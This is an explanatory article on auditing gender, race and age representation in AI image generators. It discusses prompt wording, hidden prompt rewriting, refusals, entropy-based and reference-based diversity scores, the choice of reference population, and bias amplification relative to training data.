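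German job titles have grammatical gender. "Buchhalter" can mean an accountant of any gender or specifically a man, so a literal translation of a prompt that leaves gender open may not leave it open in German. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), FLUX generated men in 52 of 87 pictures for jobs outside science and technology when the prompt used the German masculine form, and in 30 of 84 when it was in English. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. For DALL-E, the difference was 12 points with the same margin, so it could be due to chance.

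The mix of prompts can disguise such effects. Klassert and colleagues found that women made up 14.0% of construction and maintenance workers in images from English prompts and 29.5% in those from German prompts. Much of this apparent drop in stereotyping may be due to feminine job titles in the German set, such as "Buchhalterin", which specify a woman. With the basic German prompts alone, more than 80% of the faces from SD 3 Medium and Playground were male.

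When a prompt names no country, the people in the images still look as if they come from particular parts of the world. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) generated 100 images for each of ten jobs, using the prompt "A photo of a" followed by the job title. In the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image, 95% to 99% of the people in each job looked East Asian, except for politicians, 98% of whom looked White. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but a test with only one wording can't show whether it would hold for "a politician at work". Adding "in Kenya" would measure how the generator depicts people in Kenya instead of its default, so auditors should analyse prompts that name a country separately.

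Prompting for groups rather than individuals changes both the demographics of the people shown and the statistical analysis. A hundred pictures of ten surgeons contain 1,000 people but only 100 independent draws. If people in the same picture had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 1,000 people would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if the generator makes every group half women, and then a formula that treats people as independent overstates the uncertainty.

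A prompt for one person can produce an image with two figures. In *DebiasPI* (2025), DALL·E 3, given prompts with lists of attributes, produced two-panel images in 93 of 200 cases, with a person before career success on one side and after it on the other. Sometimes the gender or race changed between the panels. In all 14 images where skin tone differed, it was lighter after the success. An auditor needs to decide how to count such images before coding starts.

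### Hidden rewriting

OpenAI had already modified prompts for DALL·E 2, and it used ChatGPT to write detailed prompts for DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in images from an early trial tended to be White, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely. One example used the occupational prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian". OpenAI also tested a second rewriting step, which scored 75.3 or 77.1 on its internal measure, against 64.0 without it, but launched without this step because of trade-offs that included speed.

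Suppose ChatGPT receives 100 requests for an image of a surgeon. It adds "female" to 30 prompts and "male" to another 30, and leaves gender unspecified in the other 40. If the image model follows the specified genders and draws women for 10% of the unspecified prompts, an auditor would count 34 women. The correct figure for the product is therefore 34%, but the image model's own default is 10%. A later change to ChatGPT's instructions could change the product's figure without changing the model's default.

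The early results of rewriting were visible to developers. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that OpenAI's revised prompts frequently specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. The current arrangements differ by company and route:

| Service | Rewriting | Can the auditor see or avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through a chat model | Automatic | The revised prompt is visible |
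| Google Imagen 3 and 4 on Vertex AI | On by default | Developers can disable it; the rewritten prompt is visible if the original has fewer than 30 words |
| DALL·E 3 on Microsoft Azure, until March 2026 | Automatic | The revised prompt was visible, but developers could not disable rewriting |

The first row follows OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page on its image tool, and the other rows come from Google's *Use prompt rewriter* and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*. A separate OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, describes how to send a prompt to an image model without a chat model in between, though OpenAI's servers may still process it in other ways. Website users usually can't see how their prompts are rewritten, so an audit through the web interface can't separate the effects of prompt rewriting from those of image generation.

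An auditor who can save both the original prompt and the rewritten one can test what the rewriting does. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, gave original prompts and OpenAI's revised versions to two open image models that have no rewriting step. The revised prompts added clichés, such as kangaroos for Australia and pubs for the United Kingdom. Everything else stayed the same, so the rewriting caused the difference. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings and measured cultural objects, not demographics, but the same comparison would work for the gender of surgeons. It requires access to the revised prompts, and the researchers dropped xAI's generator from their plans when the company withdrew that access.

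Downloaded models can contain a similar step. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models that use a language model to interpret prompts against four that don't. The first group, which included Qwen-Image, produced more skewed demographics on average. These models come with built-in instructions for the language model, and removing them weakened the link between neutral job prompts and gender in the model's internal text representation. The two groups also differ in training and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect. An audit of a downloaded model should still state whether the built-in instructions were on.

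### Asking for diversity

Users and auditors can also add such instructions. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and a longer one that asked for a single person, a realistic style, no stereotypes and diversity "across the batch". The study generated ten images for each job and prompt.

| Model (neutral → diversity prompt) | Women, chief executives | Women, software engineers | Women, nurses | White chief executives |
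|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% | 10% → 40% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 60% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Grok-2 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 30% |

The full set of 25 combinations of model and job also includes teachers and athletes. The share of women moved closer to half in eight combinations, moved further from half in eight, and stayed the same distance from half in nine. In three of those nine, the images changed from all men to all women.

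The prompt wording may explain some of the flips. The published sample code requests one image at a time, so the model can't vary the people across a batch. If it responds to each request by drawing someone from a group it would otherwise leave out, such as women, ten requests will produce ten images of women.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between zero women in ten images and three in ten would still occur about one time in five. A change from zero to ten would almost never happen by chance. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests, and some of their percentages aren't possible with ten images. For example, 29% fits two out of seven, so a few images seem to be missing from the counts. DALL·E 3's neutral prompts were probably no longer neutral when they reached the image model, which could explain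 why 70% of its chief executives were women with these prompts.

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025), using a language model to rewrite occupational prompts reduced a stereotype score by 69%. The same criteria guided both the rewriting and the scoring, so the improvement may be smaller on an independent measure.

### Refusals and missing images

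Suppose a generator refuses 20 of 100 requests for a picture of a surgeon, and 20 of the 80 pictures it returns show women. Women make up 25% of the returned pictures, but their share could have been anywhere from 20% to 40% if the generator had answered every request.

Dai and colleagues received no image for 21.2% of requests to Google's Nano Banana 2 and 0.3% of those to GPT Image 2. Most of the missing images were for prompts about race, religion and professions, so the two generators' average scores are based on different sets of prompts. In *CuRe*, DALL·E 3 returned images for only 33.5% of prompts in the "People" category, compared with 98.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

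Filters that check finished pictures can distort the counts. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive images for harmless prompts, most noticeably of women. If a filter then blocks those images, the remaining pictures will contain too few women. Retrying until a picture arrives hides the fact that images were blocked. Urman and colleagues retried up to five times and then recorded the prompt as blocked, which at least keeps a record of the prompts that never produced a picture.

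Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined how audits of chat models handle refusals. When they put refusals back into the data, one scoring tool counted them as free of bias, which made a real difference between nationalities look smaller. None of the seven tools they tried detected that the models refused some groups' requests more often. Image audits should also report refusal rates separately, broken down by job and prompt wording.

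Images can also drop out of the sample after generation. Klassert and colleagues removed images without visible faces, and Sufian and colleagues excluded those on which their nine coders reached no majority. Auditors should report how many images they lost at each step for each job.

### Versions and dates

An audit of any sample size can become hard or impossible to repeat when the generator changes. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026, so nobody can repeat an audit there. GPT-image-1, which Gupta and Brown used for their small comparison, has since had several successors, including the two GPT-image-2.5 models in OpenAI's current guide. The Stable Diffusion half of their study is easier to repeat because the models can run on an ordinary computer.

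The name of the image model doesn't fully identify the commercial system an auditor tested. Urman and colleagues also list the month of collection and, for GPT-Image-1.5, the language model that rewrote the prompts, GPT-5.4 nano. If an audit takes several weeks, requesting images of the jobs in random order prevents an unannounced update from looking like a difference between surgeons and nurses.

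## What diversity scores measure

Once the images have labels, auditors usually condense the counts into a score to compare jobs and generators. The result depends on which score they choose and whether they calculate it for each prompt or for all the images together.

Suppose a generator draws 20 people for each of five occupational prompts:

| Prompt | Women | Men | Distance from parity (points) | Entropy | More than one gender? |
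|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1 | 19 | 45 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Programmer | 0 | 20 | 50 | 0 | No |
| Teacher | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Nurse | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 | No |
| Chef | 7 | 13 | 15 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Average of the five prompts | 8 | 12 | 34 | 0.44 | 60% yes |
| All 100 images pooled | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0.97 | Yes |

The marginal share is the proportion of images with a given value of one attribute, ignoring the other attributes. The marginal share of women in the pooled images is 40%. The distance from parity is the gap between that share and 50%.

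Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is higher when the next image is harder to predict. Auditors usually normalise it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $p_i$ is the share of images in category $i$. A category with no images adds nothing to the sum. The score is 0 when all the images are in one category and 1 when all the categories are equally common. For the surgeons, with logarithms to base 2, the score is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or 0.29.

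The pooled images have an entropy of 0.97, but the average over the five prompts is only 0.44, because the opposite gender skews of nurses and programmers offset each other in the pool. The pooled entropy is never lower than the average, and the two are equal only if every prompt has the same gender shares. A user who requests a programmer gets a man every time, so the average is closer to what that user experiences.

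Entropy rises fastest when a group first appears. One woman among 20 surgeons raises the score from 0 to 0.29, whereas adding three women to the chefs, so that women made up exactly half, would raise it by only 0.07. *GeoDiv* (2026), a framework for measuring how varied images of different countries are, converts entropy into an effective number of categories, which is easier to interpret. It does this by raising $e$ to the power of the entropy (in natural logarithms, before normalising). The effective number of genders is 1.22 for the surgeons and 1.91 for the chefs.

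### Variety and representativeness

Entropy measures variety, which can be calculated without a reference population. If a generator draws 19 male surgeons and one female surgeon, the entropy is 0.29 and the distance from parity is 45 points. Both figures stay the same if the genders are swapped. Representativeness is how closely the shares match a reference population, so it can change with the swap. If 25% of real surgeons are women, a 5% share of women is 20 points too low and a 95% share is 70 points too high.

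Entropy is highest when all categories are equally common, so an auditor who treats more variety as better is still using equal shares as a standard. A generator that matched an occupation's 25% share of women would have an entropy of 0.81 and rank below one that drew women half the time. With seven racial groups, a perfect score would require about 14% of the people to come from each.

The number of categories also affects normalised entropy. If half the people look White and half look Black, the score is 0.50 with a list of four groups and 0.36 with a list of seven. This makes it hard to compare race scores between audits that use different lists, or to compare race scores with gender scores.

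Auditors can compare the entropy of the output with that of real workers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) did this for written descriptions of workers in 41 occupations, produced by four language models. On a scale where four equally common racial groups would score 2, three of the models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83 and Gemini averaged 1.26, compared with 1.31 for the US workforce. But output can match the workforce's entropy without matching its racial makeup. A workforce that is 70% White and 20% Black has the same entropy as output that is 20% White and 70% Black, if the other groups' shares are the same.

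### OpenAI's results for 4o image generation

In March 2025, OpenAI published the most detailed figures it has released on who appears in its images. The company compared GPT-4o's image generator with DALL·E 3, using prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. Software labelled the gender, race and skin tone of the people shown. The figures do not cover age.

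| Share of people | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian | 7% | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
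| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI concluded that 4o showed less bias than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. 4o's images were more varied, but the combined share of the three Asian groups fell by almost half. The entropy for race still rose because the Black share grew so much. OpenAI stated that the data did not imply a single correct balance, but it also set higher entropy as a goal for future work on gender.

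For each attribute, the company reported normalised entropy, which it called "skew", and the share of prompts that produced more than one category in 20 attempts. The table below adds the entropy calculated from the pooled shares. Each cell lists DALL·E 3 first and 4o second.

| | Reported entropy | Entropy of pooled shares (calculated) | Prompts with more than one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | 0.17, 0.27 | 0.58, 0.74 | 35%, 46% |
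| Gender, groups | 0.82, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.99 | 95%, 100% |
| Race, individuals | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.21, 0.53 | 52%, 85% |
| Race, groups | 0.27, 0.50 | 0.34, 0.55 | 80%, 100% |
| Skin tone, individuals | 0.18, 0.50 | 0.23, 0.67 | 61%, 96% |
| Skin tone, groups | 0.26, 0.61 | 0.31, 0.67 | 89%, 100% |

(The gender shares for DALL·E 3's groups add up to only 96%, although a footnote says that OpenAI normalised them to 100%. The calculation rescales them.)

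The largest gap is for 4o's images of individuals, 79% of whom were male. That share gives an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27. OpenAI most likely calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results, but it didn't state how it combined the prompts.

A hypothetical set of 100 prompts shows how averaging could produce the reported numbers. Suppose 39 prompts return only men, 15 return only women, and the other 46 each return 86% men. Men make up 79% of the people, and 46% of the prompts show both genders. The 54 single-gender prompts have an entropy of 0 and the other 46 have an entropy of 0.58, so the average is 0.27. Other combinations would also produce these numbers, but most of the prompts must return only one gender or nearly so.

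Other facts support this reading. All twelve reported entropies are below the pooled ones, as averaging would guarantee. Only 46% of the prompts showed both genders in 20 attempts, but about 99% would have if every prompt had returned men 79% of the time. A different logarithm can't explain the gap between the reported and pooled entropies, since natural logarithms would give 0.51 for 79% men and make the 0.95 for groups impossible.

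For a user, the low average is more important than the overall share of women. More than half of the prompts produced 20 people of the same gender, so a user would not see a woman in about one picture in five for every job, as the overall figure of 21% might suggest.

### One exception in twenty

The share of prompts with more than one category is easy to understand, but it treats a single exception the same as an even split. If a prompt yields men 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 pictures show men is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the prompt counts as varied in 64% of sets of 20. That figure would be 23% with five pictures and over 99% with 100, although the generator's behaviour would be the same. OpenAI noted that more attempts lead to better results on this measure.

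If every prompt returned one gender 97% of the time, about 46% of the prompts would count as varied, which matches 4o's figure, but the true entropy of each prompt would be only 0.19. 4o's reported entropy of 0.27 indicates that at least some of its prompts were more mixed than that. The two scores together are therefore more informative than either alone.

Entropy also depends on the number of pictures, though less strongly. A prompt that produces 95% men has a true entropy of 0.29, but sets of 20 pictures average about 0.24, partly because many sets contain no women.

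Coding errors can also create apparent variety. If a generator draws only men and the software mislabels 1% of them as women, the prompt will count as varied in 18% of sets of 20 images. At a 5% error rate, that rises to 64%. Race is more prone to this problem than gender because software confuses several of the seven groups. OpenAI published no error rates for these labels, so it is unclear how much of the 85% for race comes from coding errors.

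Pictures of groups have an advantage on this score because each contains more people. Twenty pictures of three people show 60 people. If 5% of them were women and each person were an independent draw, 95% of sets would include both genders, compared with 64% for sets of twenty pictures of one person. This may explain part of the rise in 4o's figure for race, from 85% for individuals to 100% for groups, since the White share hardly differed (67% and 64%). The groups were clearly more balanced by gender, however, because the male share fell from 79% for individuals to 56% for groups.

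The number of prompts is missing from the results, so it isn't possible to calculate margins of error for any of these figures.

### What developers report now

Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions with Imagen 3, a 2024 model. It reported that 36% of the people whose gender was clear looked feminine. Of those, 86% looked under 35, compared with 60% of the people who looked masculine.

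A second Google test, which used generic prompts for people, shows that two diversity scores can rank the same models differently. The share of people who looked 30 or younger rose from 55.6% for Imagen 2 to 58.2% for Imagen 3, slightly further from an even split. But the share of prompts for which everyone fell into the same age band dropped from 36% to 26%, so Imagen 3 was less balanced overall but more varied within prompts. For gender, the share of prompts with only one category fell from 50% to 15%, even though the masculine share changed by only five points. That 15% can't be reliably compared with the 54% implied by OpenAI's results for 4o, because the prompts differed and Google did not report how many images it generated per prompt.

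Developers have since published much less. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialist teams evaluated representation, but gives no figures. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for the model also known as Nano Banana Pro, reports human preferences for tasks such as editing images and rendering text. The 2026 cards for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* are similar. Both list a test of "style diversity", but it concerns the style of non-natural images. None of the three Gemini cards contains demographic results. Google DeepMind says on its page for Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) that it evaluates representation.

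OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 also contains no demographic results. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often safeguards stopped sexual, hateful, violent and other prohibited images, but it has no demographic results either. Its safety tests use prompts designed to break the rules, not plain requests for a surgeon, so even a perfect result would not show who the generator draws by default.

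### Scores that need a reference population

Total variation distance is a simple measure of representativeness. If $p_i$ is the share of images in category $i$ and $q_i$ is the share in the reference population, it is

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac12\sum_i\left|p_i-q_i\right|.$$

Total variation distance is the smallest proportion of images that would have to change category to match the reference. Mucher and colleagues used it to compare race in generated images with US census data, for prompts that mentioned occupations, surnames or places. Flux Schnell had the lowest average distance, 0.310, and Imagen 4 Fast scored 0.312. For both models, an average of about 31% of the people pictured would have to look like members of another group to match the census data.

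Chance alone makes this distance greater than zero on average. With 100 images and a reference of 50% women, a generator with a 50% chance of drawing a woman in each image would have an average distance of about 0.04.

Luo and colleagues chose a different measure for *BiasIG*. They take the cosine similarity between the shares in the images, $\mathbf p$, and those in the reference population, $\mathbf q$, then add 1 and halve the result:

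$$S=\frac12\left(\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf q}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf q\rVert}+1\right)$$

If a generator draws only men and the reference is half women and half men, the cosine is 0.5/(1 × 0.707), or 0.707. The score is therefore 0.854, or 85.4 on the 0-to-100 scale that Luo and colleagues use for their results. The table compares other shares with the same reference.

| Women in the images | Total variation distance | *BiasIG* score |
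|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 99.0 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 92.9 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 87.2 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 85.4 |

A generator that never draws women thus scores only 7.5 points less than one that draws them 20% of the time. The gap is small partly because the rescaling halves every difference. Adding 1 to the cosine and dividing by 2 makes sense when the cosine can fall to −1, but shares can't be negative, so their cosine can't be either. The score therefore always lies between 50 and 100.

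The eight generators in *BiasIG* had overall scores from 82.35 to 89.32. These scores average sex, race and age over many prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, a generator that drew only men would score 85.4 against an even reference, which suggests that a generator can score in this range even if its images are severely imbalanced.

Compression can also make improvements look small. The best of three methods for reducing bias raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 86.64 to 93.44. Luo and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 7.8%, but the method halved the shortfall from a perfect score of 100.

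They also report that one image per prompt gives a score within about 1% of the score from eight images, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But a single image always puts 100% of the people in one category, so against an even reference it scores 85.4 whether it shows a woman or a man. Eight images from a generator that draws 80% men would score 92.4 on average, so the number of images should affect the score. If it hardly did, most prompts probably returned much the same kind of person in all eight images.

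*BiasIG* also includes a manifestation factor, which is meant to show why the shares are wrong by comparing paired prompts, such as a rich person and a poor person. If White people are overrepresented in both, Luo and colleagues call this "ignorance", because the generator favours one group regardless of the prompt. If White people are overrepresented among the rich and underrepresented among the poor, they call it "discrimination". All eight generators leaned towards discrimination. But the distinction depends heavily on the reference. With a reference of 60% White, a generator that drew 90% of rich people and 62% of poor people as White would count as ignorant, despite the 28-point difference. With a reference of 65%, the same images would count as discriminatory.

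Cosine similarity is least sensitive when one group dominates the reference distribution. Suppose an occupation's workers are 75% White, 12% Black, 7% East Asian and 6% South Asian. A generator that drew only White people would leave out a quarter of the workforce and have a total variation distance of 0.25, but its *BiasIG* score would be 99.

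## Choosing a reference population

Whether a generator draws "too few" women depends on the reference population. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared generated leaders with real ones at 4,397 US hospitals, using figures published in 2021. The table gives the share of men.

| Role | Real hospitals | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
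| Chief executive | 73.2% | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| Chief financial officer | 65.2% | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| Chief medical officer | 85.7% | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| Chief nursing officer | 9.4% | 46% | 7% | 38% |
| Overall | 60.1% | 86.5% | 69.5% | 50.3% |

Overall, Imagen 3 came very close to gender parity but drew a significantly smaller share of men than the hospitals employed. It drew about four times the real share of men among chief nurses and far too few men among medical and financial officers, and these errors partly cancelled out.

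The standard determines which generator does best. Averaged over the four roles, Imagen's share of men was 10 percentage points from parity and 22 from the real share, while Midjourney's was 41 from parity and 12 from the real share.

The published real share of men, 60.1%, doesn't match the study's own counts of 8,629 men among 14,246 leaders, which give 60.6%. Some hospitals lack some of these posts, so the real total includes more chief executives than chief nurses, whereas the images include 100 of each. Giving the four roles equal weight lowers the real share of men to 58.4%. This correction is small, but it could be very large for a pair of jobs such as nurse and surgeon, because there are so many more nurses.

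### Workforce, population and parity

The main argument for using today's workforce is that occupations differ in their demographic makeup. Gupta and Brown recommend it because a 50/50 standard can miss large departures from reality. Women made up 31% of SDXL's hair stylists, which is 19 points below parity but 61 points below their share of US hair stylists. For male-dominated jobs, the workforce is the more lenient standard. A generator that never draws a female construction worker is 50 points from parity but only 4 points from the workforce figure.

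Averaging across occupations can hide these differences. The 20 occupations in that audit average about 50% women in the real workforce, so the two standards give nearly the same overall shortfall of women. Measured against the workforce, the shortfall ranged from 20 percentage points for SD 3 Medium to 31 for SDXL.

One objection to the workforce standard is that it builds the effects of past discrimination into the target. It also leaves open which workers to count. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Hartley and Fisher (2025) generated 1,200 images of doctors in 30 specialties and compared them with doctors recruited into specialist training in England from 2021 to 2023. Men made up 82% of the images and 47% of the recruits. The recruits indicate the profession's future makeup, but a prompt such as "Face of a urologist" more naturally suggests someone who has finished training. As in the American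 audit by Sutera and colleagues, a comparison with all practising specialists would probably show women as less underrepresented. Neither generator produced any images of female general practitioners, which underrepresents women whichever standard is used.

The general population is a better standard for prompts such as "a person", which have no workforce to match. It is also appealing for occupations because barriers to entering a profession do not affect it. But it also leaves out real differences that have little to do with exclusion. Asian people make up 21% of the American physicians in the data that Lee and colleagues used, about three times their share of the population, so a generator that matched the population would draw too few Asian doctors. An auditor who uses this standard for occupations should at least restrict it to adults of working age, because children and most pensioners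 are not in the workforce.

Parity needs no data, never goes out of date and is the same in every country. For gender, it is also close to the general population. It works much less well for age and for ethnicity, where the target depends on how many groups are on the list. With the seven age bands in US labour tables, parity would require one worker in seven to be a teenager, but people aged 16 to 19 made up only 3.4% of American workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

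### A conclusion without a reference population

The hospital researchers found no published data on the race or ethnicity of people in these four posts. They still concluded that the generators overrepresent White leaders, who made up 94.5% of DALL·E 3's images, 75.0% of Midjourney's and 51.5% of Imagen's.

If the conclusion means that the images show a higher share of White leaders than real hospitals have, the study can't support it. If 80% of real hospital leaders were White, DALL·E 3 would show too many White leaders and the other two generators too few. All three would show too many only if the real share were below 51.5%.

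American physicians, 63% of whom are White, are a possible substitute. By that standard, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney generate too many White leaders and Imagen too few. But physicians normally hold only one of the four posts, and senior managers may differ from the profession as a whole.

The conclusion could also mean that images of leaders should be more diverse. That is a reasonable view, but it is a judgement about what generators should show. Someone who holds it could state the share they have in mind, so that others can dispute it. Even without any standard, the data show that DALL·E 3 drew a much higher share of White leaders than Imagen did.

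Lee and colleagues added "in the United States" to their prompts, so they could compare the images directly with a 2023 survey of American physicians. In images from early 2024, 82% of the physicians were White and 93% were men, compared with 63% and 62% in the survey. Naming the country makes American physicians an appropriate reference population, but the result then describes how the generators depict American physicians, which may differ from how they depict physicians when no country is named.

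### Matching a prompt to an occupation

Official statistics often have no category matching the word in a prompt. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor or a housekeeper, and these jobs have very different workforces. Gupta and Brown combined the two into a weighted average of 46% women and warned readers to treat it with caution. The table shows how the result changes with the choice of category.

| Reference for "cleaner" | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion (8–20% women) | GPT-image-1 (35% women) |
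|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | 9–21 points too low | 6 points too high |
| Both groups combined | 46% | 26–38 points too low | 11 points too low |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | 69–81 points too low | 54 points too low |

The four Stable Diffusion versions drew too few women by any of these standards, but the size of the gap is anyone's guess. For GPT-image-1, the choice also changes the direction. (Its 35% comes from only 20 images, so chance alone could move it across either of the lower two reference figures.)

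"Scientist" has a similar problem. The official category is 48% women, but it pools physicists (about 20%), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%). The scientists in Stable Diffusion's images were 1% to 18% women, below even the share for physicists.

Choosing the reference population by looking at the images can hide the bias that the audit is meant to detect. An auditor who sees that every scientist is holding a test tube might reasonably exclude psychologists. But if a generator responds to "cleaner" with men pushing floor polishers, it is showing the male-dominated version of the job, and comparing those men with janitors would make the images look accurate. It is safer to use prompts that match the official categories, such as "janitor" and "hotel housekeeper", and to choose the reference population before generating any images.

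The official category closest to "babysitter" is childcare workers, 94% of whom are women. This category may be adequate for comparing gender, but it is riskier for age, because many babysitters are teenagers and most nursery staff are not.

Some occupations have no usable figure. Girrbach and colleagues generated images for all 575 occupations on the US list but found the share of women for only 365, so more than a third could not be compared with the workforce. The Bureau doesn't publish percentages for very small occupations.

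For the remaining 365, they counted how often the majority gender in the workforce had an even larger share in the images. This happened in 74% of occupations for Flux and 62% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They described the bias in all the others as "reduced", which can be misleading. If an occupation's workforce was 92% women but its images showed 31% women, as with SDXL's images of hair stylists, this method would count the bias as reduced.

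### Race, age and country in labour tables

US labour tables, like the census, record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the figures for White, Black and Asian workers don't add up to the total because the tables omit other groups.

Suppose the official table lists an occupation as 78% White and 19% Hispanic, and 16% of the workers belong to both groups. If a generator reproduced this workforce exactly, coders who chose one label per person from a single list might label 62% White and 19% Latino. An auditor who compared the 62% with the official 78% would report a shortage of White workers that doesn't exist. The survey of physicians avoids this problem because its groups don't overlap.

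The categories are also changing. The 2024 revision of the federal standards gave Middle Eastern and North African people their own category and combined race and Hispanic ethnicity in one question. Agencies have several years to adopt it, and the 2025 labour tables still use the old standards. Once the tables change, the official White share of many occupations will fall even if the same people hold the jobs, so auditors should state the year and definitions of their reference data.

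Besides the ages of workers in each occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table of ages by sex for broad occupational groups, which is easy to misread. Its figure of 21.7% for management, business and financial occupations at ages 55 to 64 is the share of workers in that age band who have such jobs. To find the ages of the people in these jobs, the auditor has to multiply each percentage by the number of workers in its band and divide by the total number of workers in the group. The share aged 55 to 64 is 18.6%. In wider bands, 23.8% of the group are under 35, 49.7% are 35 to 54 and 26.5% are 55 or over. These figures cover everyone from accountants to chief executives, so they would be a poor standard for either occupation.

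Audits usually apply American figures to products used all over the world. The hospital researchers justify this by noting that US companies developed the tools. That may help explain the images, but it doesn't make the American workforce the right target for a user in Nairobi. The choice can matter even among English-speaking countries. If 82% of the doctors a generator depicts are men, that share is 20 points above the figure for American physicians and 35 points above the figure for recruits in England, although part of that difference comes from comparing doctors at different career stages.

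In its 2025 evaluation, OpenAI said it eventually wants to adapt images from open prompts to the user's location. If it does, auditors will have to record where each request appeared to come from and use more than one reference population.

### The training images as a standard

A generator that draws few female engineers may be reproducing its training images or exaggerating an imbalance in them. Researchers can tell which by comparing its output with the training images, but not by comparing it with the workforce.

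Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made this comparison for 62 occupations and two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images were public. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, and classified gender with CLIP. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

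$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

If women make up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, their share is 25 points below an equal split in the training images and 40 points below in the generated ones, so the amplification is 15 points.

For each occupation, the researchers first compared the generated images with 500 random training images whose captions mentioned the job. They then selected training images whose captions were more like the prompts. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are averages over the four prompts.

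| Training images used as the reference | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without explicit gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without explicit gender words | 4.35 |

The generated images are the same in every row. About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared because the reference changed.

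People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Training captions included a gender word for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the captions without a gender word, and the images with those captions show fewer women than the training images of mechanics overall. A job title can also refer to different jobs in the training data and the generated images. Many of the training images for "president" showed heads of companies and associations, while the generator mostly drew heads of state.

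Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the problem, because many of the captions specify a gender and the generator nearly always depicted the gender specified. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points.

After the matching, the remaining amplification still varied with the prompt wording, from 1.11 points with "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 with "A portrait photo of". The averages also leave out occupations in which the majority gender switched between the training and generated images, although such reversals can be some of the largest errors in an audit.

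So most of the amplification in this experiment came from comparing captions with prompts that were unlike them. Users still get the skewed images, because they type short prompts. The finding doesn't contradict audits that report amplification relative to the workforce, because those audits measure the combined effect of the training images and the generator.

A later test covered far more categories. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled almost 200 million people detected in a public collection of captioned images. For each social category, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared the share of women in images whose captions included that word to the share in 100 images from Stable Diffusion. A straight line based on the share in the captioned images predicted about 64% of the variation in the Stable Diffusion share.

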